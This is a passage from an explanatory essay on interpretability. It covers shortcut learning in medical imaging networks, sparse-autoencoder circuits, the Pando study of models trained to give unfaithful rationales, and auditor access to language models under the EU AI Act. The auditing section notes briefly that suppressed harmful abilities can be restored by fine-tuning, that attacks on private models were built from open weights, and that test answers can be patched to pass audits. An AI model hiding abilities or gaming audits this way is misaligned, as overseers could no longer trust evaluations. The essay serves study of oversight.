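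The method also avoids telling people what change would have altered the decision, since this would reveal a fact that the model uses. Zhong and colleagues argue that the law requires explanations, not advice on how to succeed next time. The CJEU doesn't require such advice either, but its only example of an explanation that might be enough is a statement of what would have changed the result.

A secret set of rules would still have an advantage under the Court's procedure for trade secrets. The lender could give the rules to a judge in confidence, and the judge could see which rule the applicant had met without running any software. The judge could then decide whether to show the applicant that rule without the extra conditions.

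## Chest X-rays and retinal photographs: asking why a network performs so well

CK asked about a credit model because of a decision it made about her, but researchers may ask about a model because it performs better than anyone expected. In 2020, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 very accurately in chest X-rays. A team at Google had earlier reported a network that could tell men's eyes from women's in photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Eye specialists knew of no way to do this. Most of the X-ray networks' success probably came from irrelevant details of the images. The retinal result has held up, but nobody has fully explained it.

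### X-rays from two sources

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained their own networks in the same way as the published ones. They drew on two collections of X-rays:

| | With COVID-19 | Without COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Collection 1 | 408 images of 262 patients, taken from scientific articles and websites | 112,120 images of 30,805 patients at one American hospital |
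| Collection 2 | 1,596 images of 1,015 patients at several hospitals around Valencia, Spain | 96,270 images of 63,939 patients at one hospital in Valencia |

Collection 1 resembles the data behind the published networks. All its positive images came from one source and all its negative images from another. If Y is 1 for a patient with COVID-19 and S is 1 for an image from the first source, then S equals Y for every image, and

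Pr[ Y = 1 given the image ] = Pr[ S = 1 given the image ]

A network that learned only to recognise the source would therefore score perfectly on this collection. It would have learned a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer in this data but not reliably elsewhere.

Knowing which hospital an X-ray came from can help predict disease, even when the link between the two is only partial. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* examined X-rays pooled from two hospitals, both of which had patients with and without pneumonia. Ranking the images only by each hospital's average rate of pneumonia gave an AUROC of 0.861, where guessing would score 0.5. A network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from them and 0.815 at a third hospital.

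DeGrave and colleagues' networks did very well on new images from the collection they were trained on. Networks trained on collection 1 lost half of their predictive performance when tested on collection 2. Networks trained on collection 2 also did much worse on collection 1, which surprised the researchers because both halves of collection 2 came from the same region.

The drop could instead have come from how the X-rays were selected. Authors tend to publish X-rays that show a disease clearly, whereas the Spanish hospitals identified patients by laboratory tests, so some of their positive X-rays may look normal. But the drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

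### Which details the X-ray networks used

To find out what the networks relied on, DeGrave and colleagues made heat maps, also called saliency maps, which colour each pixel of an image by its importance to the prediction. Their method, Expected Gradients, defines the importance of pixel i in an X-ray x as

average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (slope of f with respect to pixel i, measured at x′ + α(x − x′))

Here f is the network's output, x′ is a random COVID-negative X-ray from the training data, and α is a random number between 0 and 1. The software blends the two X-rays, measures how sensitive the output is to pixel i in the blend, and multiplies that by the difference between the two X-rays at that pixel. Over many blends, the pixels' importances add up to the gap between the output for x and the average output for the negative X-rays. A pixel that the network ignores has zero importance.

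Some maps highlighted the lungs, where a radiologist would look. Many also highlighted the letter that technicians place on an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. The style of this marker differed between the positive and negative sources. Other maps highlighted the edges of the picture, the outline of the heart, or arrows that authors had drawn on published images. In the map for one positive X-ray, the brightest areas were the bottom corners.

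The researchers also trained a pair of image generators, one to make negative X-rays look positive and the other to do the reverse. Two further networks tried to tell the altered images from real ones, and the generators learned to fool them. To discourage needless changes, the training also penalised

average of |F(G(x)) − x| + average of |G(F(y)) − y|

where G turns a negative image x into a positive one and F turns a positive image y into a negative one. An image that goes through both generators should come back unchanged. The generators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as real disease would, but they also added and removed side markers and changed the brightness of the borders.

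The heat maps describe the COVID-19 classifier, but the generators were trained without it, so on their own they show only how the two groups of images differ. The researchers linked the generators' results to the classifier by giving it the altered images, which reliably changed its prediction.

They then edited X-rays by hand, first swapping the side markers of a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Judging by the published p-values, four of these swaps raised the negative image's odds by more than the marker swap did, and none lowered the positive image's odds by more. In another X-ray, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, multiplied the odds by about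 700.

These figures come from individual images, so they show that a marker can greatly change the network's output, but not how much markers contribute to its overall accuracy.

The researchers conclude that less than half of the networks' performance came from recognising disease. Half of the performance disappeared at new hospitals, and some of the rest may depend on shortcuts that work at both the original and the new hospitals. For example, patients' positions differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both collections. Networks can also recognise a patient's sex from a chest X-ray at a new hospital. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a network could therefore gain accuracy in both by recognising men.

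For the same reason, a steady score across hospitals is encouraging but not conclusive. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) describes a network with an AUROC of 0.82 on later patients from its own hospital system and between 0.79 and 0.82 on three outside datasets. These scores are well short of perfect, and at a fixed threshold the network found only about half of the COVID-19 cases, but they are more believable than a much higher score that drops sharply on outside data.

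### Why a separate interpretable model would have missed the fault

Suppose a hospital had asked radiologists to rate the cloudiness of each part of the lungs and fitted a points score to their ratings. The score could not have used the side markers, because the radiologists would not have recorded them. It would probably have looked less accurate than the network on collection 1, where the markers revealed the answer. A hospital that compared the two accuracy figures might well have chosen the network.

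DeGrave and colleagues tried simpler models, including a logistic regression on 1,024 image features taken from a network that had learned to recognise ordinary photographs. It had the same trouble at new hospitals, and no one could have found the fault by reading its weights, because the 1,024 features have no names.

An interpretable model could have exposed the problem if someone had listed the marker's style as a feature, because that feature would have received a large weight. The electrical-grid researchers found mistakes in their data in a similar way. But they had named features to inspect, whereas with X-rays someone would have had to suspect the markers already to list their style as a feature.

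*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* applies that approach to other suspected shortcuts. It builds detectors for features such as an image's sharpness and contrast, then checks whether each detector can separate positive from negative X-rays. Sharpness and contrast were both shortcuts in COVIDx, a dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This method would help a hospital choose training data, but it shows only that a shortcut is available. Someone who already has a network still needs to test whether the network uses it.

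### Sex in retinal photographs

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) at Google wanted to estimate the risk of heart disease from photographs of the retina. They trained networks on images from 284,335 patients to predict age, blood pressure, smoking and other risk factors. The networks also predicted sex, which the team had not set out to do, with an AUROC of 0.97 in both test groups. *Investigating the capability of deep learning models to predict age* calls predictions of age and sex from the eye "previously inconceivable even to clinicians who dedicated their careers to examining retinas".

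Some later articles report the AUROC of 0.97 as 97% accuracy, which is a different measure. If the network's scores for men and women follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.97 corresponds to an accuracy of about 91%.

Both test groups came from the same two sources as the training images, so the test could not rule out shortcuts the way images from a new hospital might. Other teams have since trained their own networks to predict sex. *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) reports an accuracy of 82.9%, and *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUROC of 0.80 on a varied group of clinic patients. Retinal photographs clearly contain information about sex, though how much a network can extract depends on the patients, the images and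 the training.

Google's researchers used heat maps to look for the source of the network's predictions. Three ophthalmologists examined 100 maps for each risk factor without knowing which factor a map belonged to. For sex, the maps highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, in 78% of cases and the blood vessels in 71%. But for body mass index, which the network predicted poorly, the ophthalmologists called 99% of the maps nonspecific.

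However, Poplin and colleagues made the maps with smaller, less powerful networks, one trained for each risk factor, instead of the accurate network. The small networks are in effect surrogates whose fidelity to the accurate network is unreported, and they may rely on different parts of the eye than it does.

The retina's main vessels also pass through the optic disc, so a bright patch there on the heat map doesn't show whether the network uses the disc's size, shape or colour, or the number, width or angle of the vessels.

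### Testing the proposed cues

Colleagues suggested to Dieck et al. many explanations for the network's performance, including traces of mascara. A shortcut based on mascara would work at almost every hospital, so testing the network on new patients would not reveal it.

A more serious proposal was that the network relied on an effect of the X chromosome. Most women have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one of them off, which could leave a patchwork of light-sensitive cells in the retina. People with Turner syndrome usually have a single X chromosome and no such patchwork, so a network that relied on it should classify their eyes as male. Dieck and colleagues tested 36 retinal photographs of people with the syndrome and rejected the proposal because the network classified 33 of them as female.

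They then slid a grey square across each of 120 photographs and recorded how the prediction changed as it covered each part. Covering the optic disc strongly affected the prediction in 80% of the photographs, and covering the centre of the macula, the area of sharpest vision, did so in about half. This suggested that the size or shape of these parts, or the distance between them, differed between the sexes. To check, the researchers drew boxes around both parts by hand in 15,000 photographs. The measurements for men and women largely overlapped, so this explanation was wrong or at least far from sufficient.

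After looking through hundreds of photographs, the team noticed the angles between the main vessels near the optic disc and confirmed by measurement that they correlate with sex. They taught the cue to volunteers in an online quiz. The 210 people who finished answered correctly about 54% of the time, and the best about 70%, compared with 82.9% for the network. Ophthalmologists did no better than anyone else. The scores may be low partly because angles are hard to judge by eye, but Dieck and colleagues think the network also uses features nobody has identified.

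Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, developed a more careful procedure. They trained a network on 4,746 photographs and used explanation methods only to collect ideas about what might differ between the sexes. They tested all the ideas on 100 separate photographs, then retested the promising ones on another 400. This time they corrected for the number of tests, because when many useless ideas are tested, a few will pass by chance.

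Five differences remained. The table gives each as d, the gap between the male and female averages divided by the standard deviation. The last column roughly estimates how well each measurement alone would separate the sexes, using AUROC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ is again the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. This formula assumes that the measurement's values follow bell curves of equal width for the two sexes.

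| Difference in men's retinas | d | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| More junctions in the vessel network | 0.299 | 0.58 |
| More vessel branches | 0.272 | 0.58 |
| Darker area around the optic disc | 0.243 | 0.57 |
| Greater total length of vessels | 0.206 | 0.56 |
| More vessel area in one quarter of the retina | 0.194 | 0.55 |

If the five measurements were independent, together they would give an AUROC of about 0.65, but they probably are not, since blood vessels with more branches usually have more junctions. An AUROC of 0.97 would need a combined d of about 2.7, so the confirmed differences account for only a small part of what Google's network could detect. The p-values ranged from 0.014 to 0.048 and all 400 photographs came from one hospital's image bank, so the study is worth repeating elsewhere.

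### What heat maps leave out

Delavari and colleagues say that heat maps show which locations a network uses, but not which features matter there. The same is true of one network designed to be interpretable, which adds up evidence from separate patches of the image. It found mostly evidence that the patient was male at the optic disc and mostly evidence that the patient was female at the macula, but nobody could say what that evidence was.

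Viewers have to interpret the highlighted areas themselves, and may see in them what they already believe. A doctor who sees highlighted lungs might assume that the network has recognised pneumonia, when it has responded to the brightness of the whole picture. The maps for blood pressure highlighted vessels, which Google's researchers took as an encouraging sign that the predictions would generalise. They may be right, but the map would look just as sensible if the network had used the vessels to estimate age, which is linked to blood pressure.

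Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, measured whether sensible-looking maps tend to accompany correct predictions. They trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital to detect findings such as fluid or an enlarged heart. They then tested the networks on 25,554 X-rays from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi.

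Most of their maps came from Grad-CAM, a method that colours an image by how strongly each area supports a finding. For 520 findings at Stanford, they checked whether the map's brightest point fell inside the area radiologists had outlined. It did 57.5% of the time for the better network and 38.1% for the other. Radiologists asked to mark the same findings with a single point were right 88.8% of the time.

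To measure how concentrated a map was on the chest, the researchers used

enrichment = share of the map's importance inside the chest ÷ share of the image that the chest covers

If the chest covers half of an image and has 80% of the importance, the enrichment is 1.6. The better network's enrichment was typically about 1.6, for both correct detections and false alarms. The table gives the AUROC for how well the network's confidence and the enrichment of its maps each separated the two.

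| Better network | Original hospital | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detections that were false alarms | 64% | 47% | 57% |
| Separation by enrichment | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Separation by confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Change from adding enrichment to a confidence-based detector | +0.002 | −0.009 | −0.023 |

At two of the three sites, whether a map highlighted the chest did not help predict whether the detection was correct. In Hanoi it helped somewhat, but adding it still made the error detector worse. At a given level of confidence, detections with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong at the original hospital but less likely to be wrong in Hanoi, so a rule learned at the first hospital was misleading there. Across both networks and all sites, the results rule out a gain of more than 0.011.

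For some networks there is also a mathematical reason not to treat a heat map as a second opinion. The last stage of such a network holds several grids, each recording how strongly a learned pattern appears at every place p in the image. The network averages each grid and adds the averages with weights w:

score = b + w₁ × average of A₁ + w₂ × average of A₂ + …

A class activation map, a close relative of Grad-CAM, colours place p by M(p) = w₁A₁(p) + w₂A₂(p) + …, so

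score = b + average of M(p)

The map is the score spread out over the image. If the score is too high, the map will be too bright as well.

The maps did depend on what the networks had learned, because resetting the final layer to random values changed them completely. A map can therefore describe a network correctly and still not help anyone spot its mistakes. The test is limited, though, because enrichment records only whether a map concentrates on the chest, and a radiologist looking at the whole map might notice more. Chapagai and colleagues also looked for errors in single cases, whereas DeGrave and colleagues used many maps to find a systematic fault in the network, then checked their suspicions by editing images. Hatherley and colleagues' defence of approximate explanations for doctors would need such explanations to help in single cases.

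### From the model to the world

The credit for body mass index in Chen and colleagues' survey data depended on whether the explanation was true to the model or true to the data. The heat maps in the X-ray study, which Janizek also worked on, are true to the model. They give credit to the side marker because the network uses it. That helps someone deciding whether to trust the network, but the marker would teach nothing to someone who wants to know what COVID-19 looks like.

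An explanation that was true to the data would not have helped that person either. In collection 1, both the marker and cloudy lungs occur with the disease, so an explanation that follows the links between features would attribute the prediction partly to each. The fault is in the data, which misrepresent the world, so a further check on new data from elsewhere is necessary. *Model Science* (2025) allows for this by treating the world, the data collected from it and the model as three separate things.

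The two imaging cases need different checks:

| Claim | Side markers in X-rays | Vessels in the retina |
|---|---|---|
| The network uses the feature | Yes. Swapping markers changed the prediction far more than swapping nearly any random patch | Likely. Covering the area around the optic disc changed the prediction, but this also covers the disc |
| The feature goes with the outcome in new cases | No. Marker styles vary by hospital, not by disease | Yes, weakly. Men had slightly more branches in 400 new photographs |

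Neither claim implies the other. Dieck and colleagues' network did not reveal the colour difference between the sexes that earlier researchers had reported. But the team had increased the photographs' contrast before training, which removed much of the variation in colour, so this result is no evidence that men's and women's retinas have the same colour. Delavari and colleagues did find a difference in darkness. Conversely, their 400 photographs confirm that the vessels differ between men and women, but they do not prove that the network relies on those differences. To prove that, somebody would have to alter only the vessels in a photograph and see whether the prediction changed.

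The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that the main obstacle to understanding the world through a model is a lack of scientific evidence for the link between the model and its subject, not the model's complexity. The X-ray networks are a good example. Doctors already knew that COVID-19 changes the lungs, but there was no evidence that the networks responded to those changes, and editing the images produced evidence that they often responded to something else. A simpler model of the same X-rays would also have lacked evidence linking it to the disease.

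Her argument fits the retinal network less well. There is good evidence that its predictions track a real difference between men and women, but researchers can't describe the difference, and they can't gather evidence about a feature they can't name. The network's complexity is an obstacle here, even if it is not the only one.

An interpretable model needs the same evidence. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) recalls the statistician Leo Breiman's complaint that researchers drew conclusions about causes from simple regressions without checking whether the regressions fitted the data. A feature that matters in an inaccurate model may not matter in the world. The X-ray networks show that accuracy is not enough either if researchers have measured it only on data with the same flaw as the training data.

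### Returning a confirmed finding to an interpretable model

Once researchers can name and measure a feature, they can put it into a model that people can follow. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes a logistic regression that predicts the sex of young adults with an AUROC of 0.779. It uses measurements that eye doctors already knew, such as the angles of the vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colour around it. The regression shows whether each feature makes a prediction of female or male more likely. Women's retinas, for example, had a more oval disc and more green and blue light. Delavari and colleagues warn that the study tested about 40 measurements on the same data without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

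The measurements in that regression came from doctors' knowledge. Explaining a network produced another candidate, the number of vessel junctions, which a researcher could now add to see whether the AUROC rises. Similarly, in the COVID-19 X-ray study, DeGrave and colleagues recommend training future systems to predict a numerical rating of the signs of disease visible in the lungs, which a radiologist can check, instead of just a yes or no.

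The regression still falls well short of 0.97, even allowing for the different groups of people. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) says that the features behind the network's predictions remain elusive. A researcher who had trained only the regression would have had no reason to suspect that it was missing so much.

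## Large language models: explaining a system its users cannot retrain

A researcher who can't explain a retinal network can still fit a regression to the same photographs. Few people have a comparable option with a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Such a model takes in text and predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, and it writes an answer one token at a time.

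Suppose a regulator suspects that a popular chatbot changes its answers to suit each user's political views. The regulator has neither the computing power nor the text to train a second model. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A leading chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 40,000 years to perform that many. Developers also tend to keep their training text secret. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the EU's AI Office wrote in August 2026 to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training text.

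Money alone would not solve the problem, because the regulator is asking about the chatbot people already use, and another model from the same Rashomon set might not have its fault.

### Finding features and circuits

For every token, each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers called activations. A single number in the list often responds to many unrelated things. One hypothesis, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than the list has numbers, so each concept is spread over many of them. Researchers who have the weights can try to separate the concepts again:

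1. They run the model on a large amount of text and save the list of activations, h, that one layer produces for each token.
2. They train a small network called a sparse autoencoder to rebuild each list from a few entries in a large dictionary: h ≈ c + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … Each entry d is a direction, called a feature, and a is its strength. Training minimises the average squared error of the rebuilt lists, while allowing only a few nonzero strengths for any one token.
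3. They read the passages where a feature is strongest. If the passages are all about Texas, they label the feature "Texas".
4. They train a related network, called a transcoder, that uses features to rebuild a layer's output from its input. The contribution of feature i to a later feature j is then roughly aᵢ × wᵢⱼ, where w is the weight between them. The features with the largest contributions form a circuit.
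5. They strengthen or weaken a feature inside the original model and check whether its output changes as the circuit predicts.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used this approach on the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The circuit ran from "Dallas" to features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from another sentence, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

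This intervention shows that the middle step influences the answer, which labels alone could not show. The circuit may still be incomplete, and the researchers reported that their circuits gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the sentences they tried.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes two further limits of such methods. The circuits do not fully explain attention, the part of a language model that moves information from one token to another. The weights between features are also noisy, so researchers must work out a new circuit for each piece of text. An earlier method that built circuits from sparse features needed thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a model's behaviour.

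### Models with a planted rule

A regulator might learn as much by asking the chatbot why it gave an answer as by examining its internals. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tests when internal access adds anything, using models whose true rules the researchers knew. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2, a small open model with 2 billion parameters, to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden decision trees. One group of copies, for example, decided whether to buy a car. Each case listed ten facts, and the tree used between one and four of them.

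A third of the copies learned to add a faithful rationale after each answer, which named the facts in the real rule. Another third learned to add an unfaithful rationale, which described a different rule based on other facts. The rest learned only to answer yes or no.

The investigator, GPT-5.1, received a copy's answers to ten random cases and the output of at most one tool, then wrote down its guess at the rule. GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 other cases. The table gives the fidelity of the recovered rule, which is the percentage of those 90 cases where GPT-4.1's answer matched the copy's.

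| What the investigator had besides the ten answers | No rationale | Faithful rationale | Unfaithful rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

The researchers got the stated reasons by beginning the model's reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and letting the model finish the sentence. This worked better than any tool that used the model's internals when the reasons were faithful, but slightly worse than the ten answers alone when they were unfaithful.

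Relevance patching is a gradient-based method that traces each fact's influence through the model. It improved on the ten answers by 4.7 points with no rationale and by 3.7 with a misleading one. Sparse features and circuit tracing gave no reliable improvement. The 90% confidence intervals extend about two points either side of each figure, so most of the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

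A simple program without access to the model's internals came close to the best result. It searched for decision trees that fitted the ten answers and combined their predictions by vote, scoring 77.1% with no rationales and 78.5% with unfaithful ones. But the program was given the rule's form, a decision tree, and nobody can give a regulator that information about a chatbot.

The paper also proves a limit on what any internal tool can add. Let Y be the model's answer to a new case X, D the answers already seen, V the stated reasons and W the tool's output. For an investigator who makes the best possible use of the information,

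gain in accuracy from W ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

I is the mutual information, which measures how much W still reveals about Y to someone who knows the rest. If the stated reasons reveal the whole rule, I is zero and the tool can add nothing. If I is 0.02 nats, the gain is at most 10 percentage points. A real investigator can do worse than this ideal one because extra information can be distracting.

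The researchers examined what made each tool's score for a fact rise or fall. Whether the fact belonged to the hidden rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in scores for relevance patching, 19% for gradients and no more than about 2% for sparse features. Some tools' scores depended mainly on which fact was being scored. A car's colour, for instance, might be prominent inside the model even if it doesn't affect the decision.

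The sparse features may have had an unfair disadvantage. They came from a public collection made for Gemma 2 before the researchers trained the hidden rules into it, so the collection may have lacked the right features. Gemma 2 is also far smaller than the models people use, and ordinary conversations do not come with ten labelled facts.

The test was easier than real audits in some ways, but the methods still struggled with complicated rules. When the tree used four facts, the investigator scored 57% to 61% with every tool, while always giving the more common answer could score up to 60%. Relevance patching was still much better at identifying which facts mattered, but the investigator could not recover the exact rule from ten cases.

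With only three answers to learn from, internal access through relevance patching added about ten points, and this advantage shrank as the number of answers grew. The investigator could not choose its cases, and an auditor who could change one fact at a time might need less internal access.

### Building concepts into the model

The company Guide Labs argues that developers should stop trying to explain language models after training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that routes its predictions through labelled concepts.

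The team first needed the labels. Its software extracted hundreds of millions of descriptive tags from documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and labelled over a trillion tokens of text. Steerling learned to predict these concepts along with the text. Just before the model chooses a token, a module adds up the concepts' contributions:

score of token y = φ₁(y) + φ₂(y) + … + ρ(y)

Here φ is the contribution of one concept and ρ is what the concepts leave unexplained. If a concept for state capitals contributes 3 points to the score of "Austin", removing that contribution lowers the score by exactly 3, as in an additive model.

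Steerling also learned to fill in missing tokens in text, so an analyst can hide a word and measure how the prediction changes without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input. This training avoids a problem similar to the one with the FICO network, whose explanations relied on borrowers who could not exist.

Steerling's average score on standard tests is within about 10% of the averages for open models of similar size, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Because of that difference in training, the comparison can't show how much the concepts reduce performance. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the concept module, across a thousandfold range of computing power. They found that the module reduced performance slightly and that the reduction did not grow with scale. Both comparisons come from Steerling's developer.

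However, a person can follow only the last step of Steerling's calculation, because an ordinary neural network computes the concepts' strengths. The concept module has about 4% of the model's parameters, and Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim the whole model is understandable. A concept's label can also be incomplete. For example, a concept called "sports" could carry hidden information about gender.

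Critics of post-hoc explanation argue that ordinary training rewards only good predictions. It does not reward a model for storing concepts in separable pieces, responding sensibly when a word is missing, or giving reasons that match its calculation. An analyst who looks for these properties afterwards may find something that only resembles them. For instance, a classifier may detect a concept in a model's activations even if the model does not use that information. Sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points find different features, and random autoencoders have matched trained ones on some tests.

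Madsen and colleagues accept that post-hoc methods can succeed in principle, but they correctly object that nothing guarantees it. An analyst can still test an explanation that comes without a guarantee. The change from "Austin" to "Sacramento" is evidence that the Texas features mattered, however the researchers found them. In Pando, relevance patching helped predict new decisions even though nobody had trained the models to support it.

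Critics also object that a faithful explanation depends on which of many equally good models training happened to produce. This isn't a drawback for a regulator who is asking about one particular model.

### Models with most connections removed

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make more of a language model's calculation readable. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. With so few connections, a model is less able to spread a concept over many neurons.

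They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they fixed as many parts of the model at their average values as they could while it still performed well. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well.

One circuit closes quoted text in Python, where the closing quotation mark must match the opening one, whether single or double. The circuit has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron becomes active at either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the quoted text is about to end, an attention step uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark.

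Gao and colleagues tested their circuits by holding parts of the model at their average values. The model still performed the task when they did this to everything outside a circuit, but its performance dropped severely when they did it only to the circuit's parts. This supports the claim that the model uses these circuits to perform the task, though they say the test is not perfect.

Another circuit allowed a stronger check. This circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. In a simplified version, two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two brackets in 40 tokens give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 from one bracket in 10 tokens. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would close a long nested list with one bracket instead of two, and it did. Dense models of similar ability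 made the same mistake.

These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and the researchers could not keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They explained three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They do not expect anyone to train the most advanced models this way.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) takes an approach that requires less compute: it limits how many neurons can be active at once. This makes the model's neurons easier to label, and the paper proposes using such models to test methods for finding features in ordinary models.

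### Linking a sparse model to an existing one

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense model. They trained the sparse model alongside small networks called bridges, which translate between the two models' activations at each layer. The training made the sparse model's predictions resemble the dense model's, even when the calculation began in one model and finished in the other. The sparse model is therefore a kind of surrogate, trained to match the dense model's intermediate steps as well as its answers.

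They then gave both models text that opened with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they changed the value that records the kind of mark, as if the text had opened with a single one. A bridge translated this change into the dense model's activations, which made the dense model much more likely to close the text with a single mark.

In a second experiment, they altered the value that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model became more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker. Both experiments used a small, four-layer dense model, and the researchers call the results preliminary. The interventions suggest that the dense model stores this information where the bridge predicts, but they do not show that it uses the same circuit as the sparse model.

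Another approach is to train an existing model further so that it uses fewer connections. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) did this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found that the new circuits overlapped with the old ones by only about 40% to 50%. The paper treats this as an expected result of simplifying the model, but it is a serious limitation for an auditor, because an explanation of the simplified model may be wrong about the model people use.

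The gap in scale is also large. Steerling trained on about 1.35 trillion tokens, and a common rule of thumb gives its computing cost:

6 × 8 billion parameters × 1.35 trillion tokens ≈ 6.5 × 10²² operations

Training Grok 4 took nearly 8,000 times as much computing power as training Steerling, if Epoch AI's estimate is right. OpenAI's sparse models are even smaller, with at most tens of millions of nonzero weights compared with Steerling's 8 billion parameters. If a sparse model as capable as Grok 4 needed 100 times Grok 4's computing power, training it would take about 5 × 10²⁸ operations.

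### What auditors miss with queries alone

When Casper and colleagues reviewed the subject in early 2024, outside auditors of the leading private models had mostly received query access and little else. Deeper access would allow several further tests:

| Access | What an auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Queries | Compare the answers given to conservative and liberal users |
| Gradients and activations | Search directly for inputs that cause a failure, and look for the user's politics inside the model |
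| Further training | Check whether harmful abilities return after a few examples |
| Development records and data | Trace a fault to the training text or to a decision by the developer |

Gradients make the search for failures much more efficient. Without them, an auditor has to guess which inputs to try or estimate the gradients from many queries. Researchers first built some of the most effective attacks on private models using the weights of open models.

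Further training matters because developers often suppress a harmful ability without removing it. A model might refuse to give dangerous instructions until somebody trains it on a few harmful examples. An auditor who can only send queries could miss the ability, but anyone who later obtained the weights could restore it.

Casper and colleagues discuss a chatbot that tailors its answers to the user's politics. An auditor with only query access can look for examples, but finding none doesn't prove that the chatbot never does this. With access to activations, the auditor could train a classifier to predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics, though a better classifier might still succeed. If the classifier succeeds, it shows only that the activations contain this information, as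 Madsen and colleagues point out. To test whether the model uses it, the auditor would have to alter the activations and see whether the answers change.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that queries also have advantages, since auditors can use the same tests on any kind of model and the results show how the system really behaves. But the results show this only if the system behaves the same way outside the audit. A developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

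Pando gives some reason to doubt that reading a model's internals will help much, since the best method added only a few points. But the case for deeper access does not depend on understanding the model, because an auditor can still use gradients to find a harmful input or train the model further to uncover a hidden ability.

Developers worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their own programs on the developer's computers without being able to copy the weights, or giving them full access in a secure room on the developer's premises. Nuclear inspectors already work on site, and the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 of them.

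### What the European Commission can demand

Until August 2026, the European Commission depended on developers to offer it access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that OpenAI volunteered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but that the Commission still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model after four or five meetings with the company.

The Commission's powers to enforce the EU's AI Act against makers of general-purpose models, which include the models behind chatbots, took effect on 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can restrict a model's availability and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

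Under *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may evaluate a model only if the information a company has supplied is not enough to judge whether it is obeying the Act, or if the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, is investigating systemic risks from one of the most powerful models. The Commission's request for access must state its purpose and legal basis, and the Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

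The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what access it may demand:

- queries through a programming interface
- internal access, up to everything that the company's own employees have
- the source code and the model's weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
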